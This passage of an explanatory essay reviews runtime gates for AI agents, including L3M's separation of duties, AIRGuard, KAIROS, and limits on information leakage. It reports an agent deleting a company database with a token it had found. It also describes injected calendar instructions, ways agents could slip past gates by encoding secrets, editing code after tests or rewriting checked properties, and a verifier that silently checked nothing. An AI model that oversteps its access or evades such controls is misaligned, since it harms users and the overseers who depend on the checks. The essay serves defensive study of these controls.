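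*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also measured both attack success and the completion of legitimate tasks. Its gate treats documents and web pages as information that can never authorize anything. A document may suggest an email address, for example, but only the user's task or the organisation's policy can justify sending an email there. On one benchmark, the gate cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. On another, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of legitimate tasks with this gate, compared with 52% and 42% with two rival defences. That test had only 50 legitimate tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but gates clearly differ a lot in how much useful work they block.

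### L3M and the separation of duties

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents. The system applies the accounting principle of separation of duties to software. Nobody who can write something that has an effect may also authorize it, and no process that can read private data may also send it out.

An L3M agent may edit a build file, which lists the commands that turn source code into a working program, but only a person can approve it. The approval covers a digital fingerprint of the exact bytes that the person read, including any scripts the file calls. If the agent changes one character, the system refuses to run the file until a person approves it again. The agent can run an unchanged file any number of times but can't add its own arguments. This closely resembles Clark and Wilson's arrangement for certified procedures.

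Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment example is less strict on this point. The testing service's sample statement includes the request's identifier but not a fingerprint of the tested code. If the agent edited the code after the tests and before the statement expired, every signature would still be valid. The hub could catch the edit by requiring the fingerprint in all three statements to match that of the code it deploys.

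For larger builds, Eisenach and colleagues suggest using two agents. The builder downloads public packages before it has access to the private source code, then compiles that code with no network connection. It can't run the compiled program. The runner can run the program but can't change it. If planted instructions hijacked the builder, it could still produce a malicious program, but the program wouldn't run until the agent in charge handed it to the runner, which has no network connection and can write only to a fresh folder.

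The protection would still work if both agents used the same language model, because it comes from limits on what each agent can do, not from one agent noticing the other's mistakes.

L3M uses a second model to review commands that it can neither undo nor confine. The reviewer and the agent exchange arguments for a round or two, and a person decides only if they still disagree. In trials on 37 programming tasks, about 90% of reviewed commands were eventually judged safe, and 2.4% would have reached a person. Review increased the number of model calls by about 85%, but the trials did not measure how many dangerous commands it catches.

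Confinement lowered the agent's success rate more. When the agent had no command line and could use only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance, its success rate over three attempts fell from 41.7% to 27.0%. Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned the system, so the loss may shrink.

### Named actions and their effects

A rule about the action "deploy to production" covers only that action. An agent that isn't allowed to deploy may still be able to edit a settings file on the live server, with much the same result for customers. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database by sending a request directly to the hosting company, using a token it had found. A gate attached to a tool called "delete database" would not have received that request.

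L3M therefore classifies a tool by what its code can touch, such as files, the network or other agents, and not by its name. If a tool's programmer declares its effects to be more reversible than they are, L3M won't start. KAIROS runs the agent inside a virtual machine and checks the file changes and network requests that come out, rather than the tools. It does this whether the changes and requests began as a tool call or in a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier. Each check adds about two milliseconds.

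But effects can be hard to interpret. A payment request for $12,000 looks the same at the edge of the virtual machine whether or not the chairs arrived. KAIROS also can't reliably trace information that an agent has disguised, for instance by encoding a password before sending it. A gate on effects can ensure that nothing leaves the machine unchecked, but it may need signed evidence from elsewhere to decide whether to allow a payment.

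Surapani and colleagues show how a gate's position limits the evidence it can check. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A gate at the email service receives a valid credential and an external recipient. Unless it gets more information, it must either refuse all external email or allow this one. A gate inside the agent's own software can detect that the request came from an invitation and not from the user, but another agent might send the email by a route that bypasses this gate. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several gates together.

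### What the gate takes on trust

The best argument for relying on gates alone is that the deployment rule is only a few lines long, anyone can read it, and it stays the same when the company replaces its model. However, Salfeld-Nebgen carefully notes limits that leave a large role for certification.

A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. In the deployment example, the agent may have written the tests as well as the checkout page. If both contain the same error about the shop's refund policy, the testing service will correctly report that the tests passed. The prescribing example has a similar weakness, since a drug-interaction service can check a new drug only against the medicines on record.

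Somebody must therefore certify the sources of evidence beforehand, by deciding whether the tests are demanding enough, whether the scanner finds enough weaknesses, and whether the reviewers are independent of the agent. The proposal replaces certifying the agent with certifying these sources. This is often worthwhile, because a scanner has a narrower job than an agent and many companies can share the cost of testing it.

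The rule can also be wrong. The shop's rule would permit a deployment in the busiest hour of its biggest sale, because the people who wrote it didn't consider sales. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves it to the organisation to decide which actions need a rule and to make sure each rule is correct.

That choice is difficult because an agent may attempt actions that nobody listed. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* proposes refusing every undefined action and recording its name, so that an operator can define it and write a rule. The record has one line for each kind of action, however often the agent tries it, because a refused agent tends to retry and could otherwise fill the database. Refusing undefined actions is safer than governing only the listed ones, but legitimate work that needs an undefined action has to wait for someone to write a rule. It also has no effect on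 an agent that an employee set up without connecting it to the gate.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose an agent may read confidential contracts and email outside lawyers. A gate that checks each request separately will allow it to read a contract and then email the contents to a lawyer for the other side. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary policy software is badly suited to this problem because it is designed to evaluate each request without a record of earlier ones. A gate that kept a record of what the agent had read could refuse the email.

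Uchibeke acknowledges the same weakness. The sample permissions in *Before the Tool Call* allow $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day, but the rules in the March version could not refer to earlier calls, so the gate probably could not have enforced the daily cap. Six payments of $5,000 would total $30,000, yet each would have satisfied the rule on single payments. Uchibeke was drafting a version that keeps running totals.

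Running totals work for money, as they would have at Knight Capital, but information is harder to total. An assistant with access to a calendar, a location history and an address book might work out that a colleague is seeing a cancer specialist, although none of the three records mentions it. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and rated ten families of controls against seven requirements. At least one family covered each requirement more than partially, except the requirement to limit what an agent can learn or reveal by combining permitted actions. The finding concerns cumulative use of information, so it doesn't mean spending caps are missing.

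Qin and colleagues' gate records earlier steps and becomes stricter when it detects a dangerous sequence, such as reading a secret and then contacting the network. It detects only sequences that someone has anticipated.

Eisenach and colleagues suggest limiting the amount of information instead. One agent has a company's private source code but no network access. It sends questions to a second agent, which can search the web but can't read the code. If the first agent's entire communication is padded to a fixed length of *k* bytes, and nothing else passes between the two:

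information about the code that can leak ≤ 8*k* bits

A message limited to 200 bytes can reveal at most 1,600 bits, however many searches the second agent makes. That protects a large program well but wouldn't protect an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. L3M does not yet enforce this limit, and the timing of messages could also reveal information.

### Which agent asked

None of the three statements in the deployment example identifies the model that wrote the checkout page, the instructions it had or the tools it used. These details matter less than they would without a gate, but they still matter because the gate will let some bad deployments through. If one model proposes bad deployments fifty times as often as another, about fifty times as many will get past the same gate. The company can learn which kind of model it has by testing it. The model also matters for everything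 the agent does that isn't behind a gate.

Knowing which components were running also helps after an accident. A model reads tool descriptions when it decides which tool to call, and *Five Primitives* points out that a changed description can alter an agent's behaviour without any change to its code. Without a record of the description in use at the time, the company may be unable to tell a bad decision by the model from tampering by an outsider.

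As a possible remedy, Surapani and colleagues discuss tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change to these would invalidate the credentials, and someone would have to authorize the agent again. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, this could be a fourth attestation that the agent now running is the version the company tested. The gate would then enforce the certificate instead of replacing it. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the company would need the developer to provide part of that attestation.

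### Certifying the gate

A gate is itself a program, and a mistake in it affects every action that passes through. But its rules are much easier to certify than a language model. The deployment rule has six conditions, each either met or not, so a tester can try all 2⁶ = 64 combinations and confirm that the rule permits only one. Uchibeke's rules are similarly simple, using only comparisons and lists, with no loops.

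The software around the rules is harder to get right. Uchibeke assumes that the agent's framework always calls the gate and follows its decision. Deng and colleagues found frameworks and workflows that lost approvals or carried out rejected actions, so a company should test that assumption for each framework it uses. Uchibeke's gate normally refuses everything when it can't reach its policy service, but an operator can switch it to allow everything and might forget to switch it back.

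Eisenach and colleagues went beyond testing L3M by writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. They proved, for example, that under the default settings an action that L3M can neither undo nor confine always goes to review. While working on the proofs, they also found that they had wrongly assumed an agent's permissions always stay within those stored for the agent at the top of its chain. This is false one level down, where an agent also receives access to its parent's own records, so they had to prove a more complicated statement.

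These proofs cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that the checks work together as intended. The system also relies on the Linux operating system, the Lean compiler and six small files of C code. If agents are allowed to improve L3M, an agent whose change breaks a proved property can't build the new version, but it could get around this by rewriting the property. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want somebody other than the agent to control the list of properties.

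A gate can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Five Primitives* describes a component of its authors' own system that was meant to verify the log of decisions but verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The component raised an alarm only when it found a problem, and it found none because it was checking nothing. The company could have caught the failure on the first day by giving the component a forged record and checking whether it raised an alarm.
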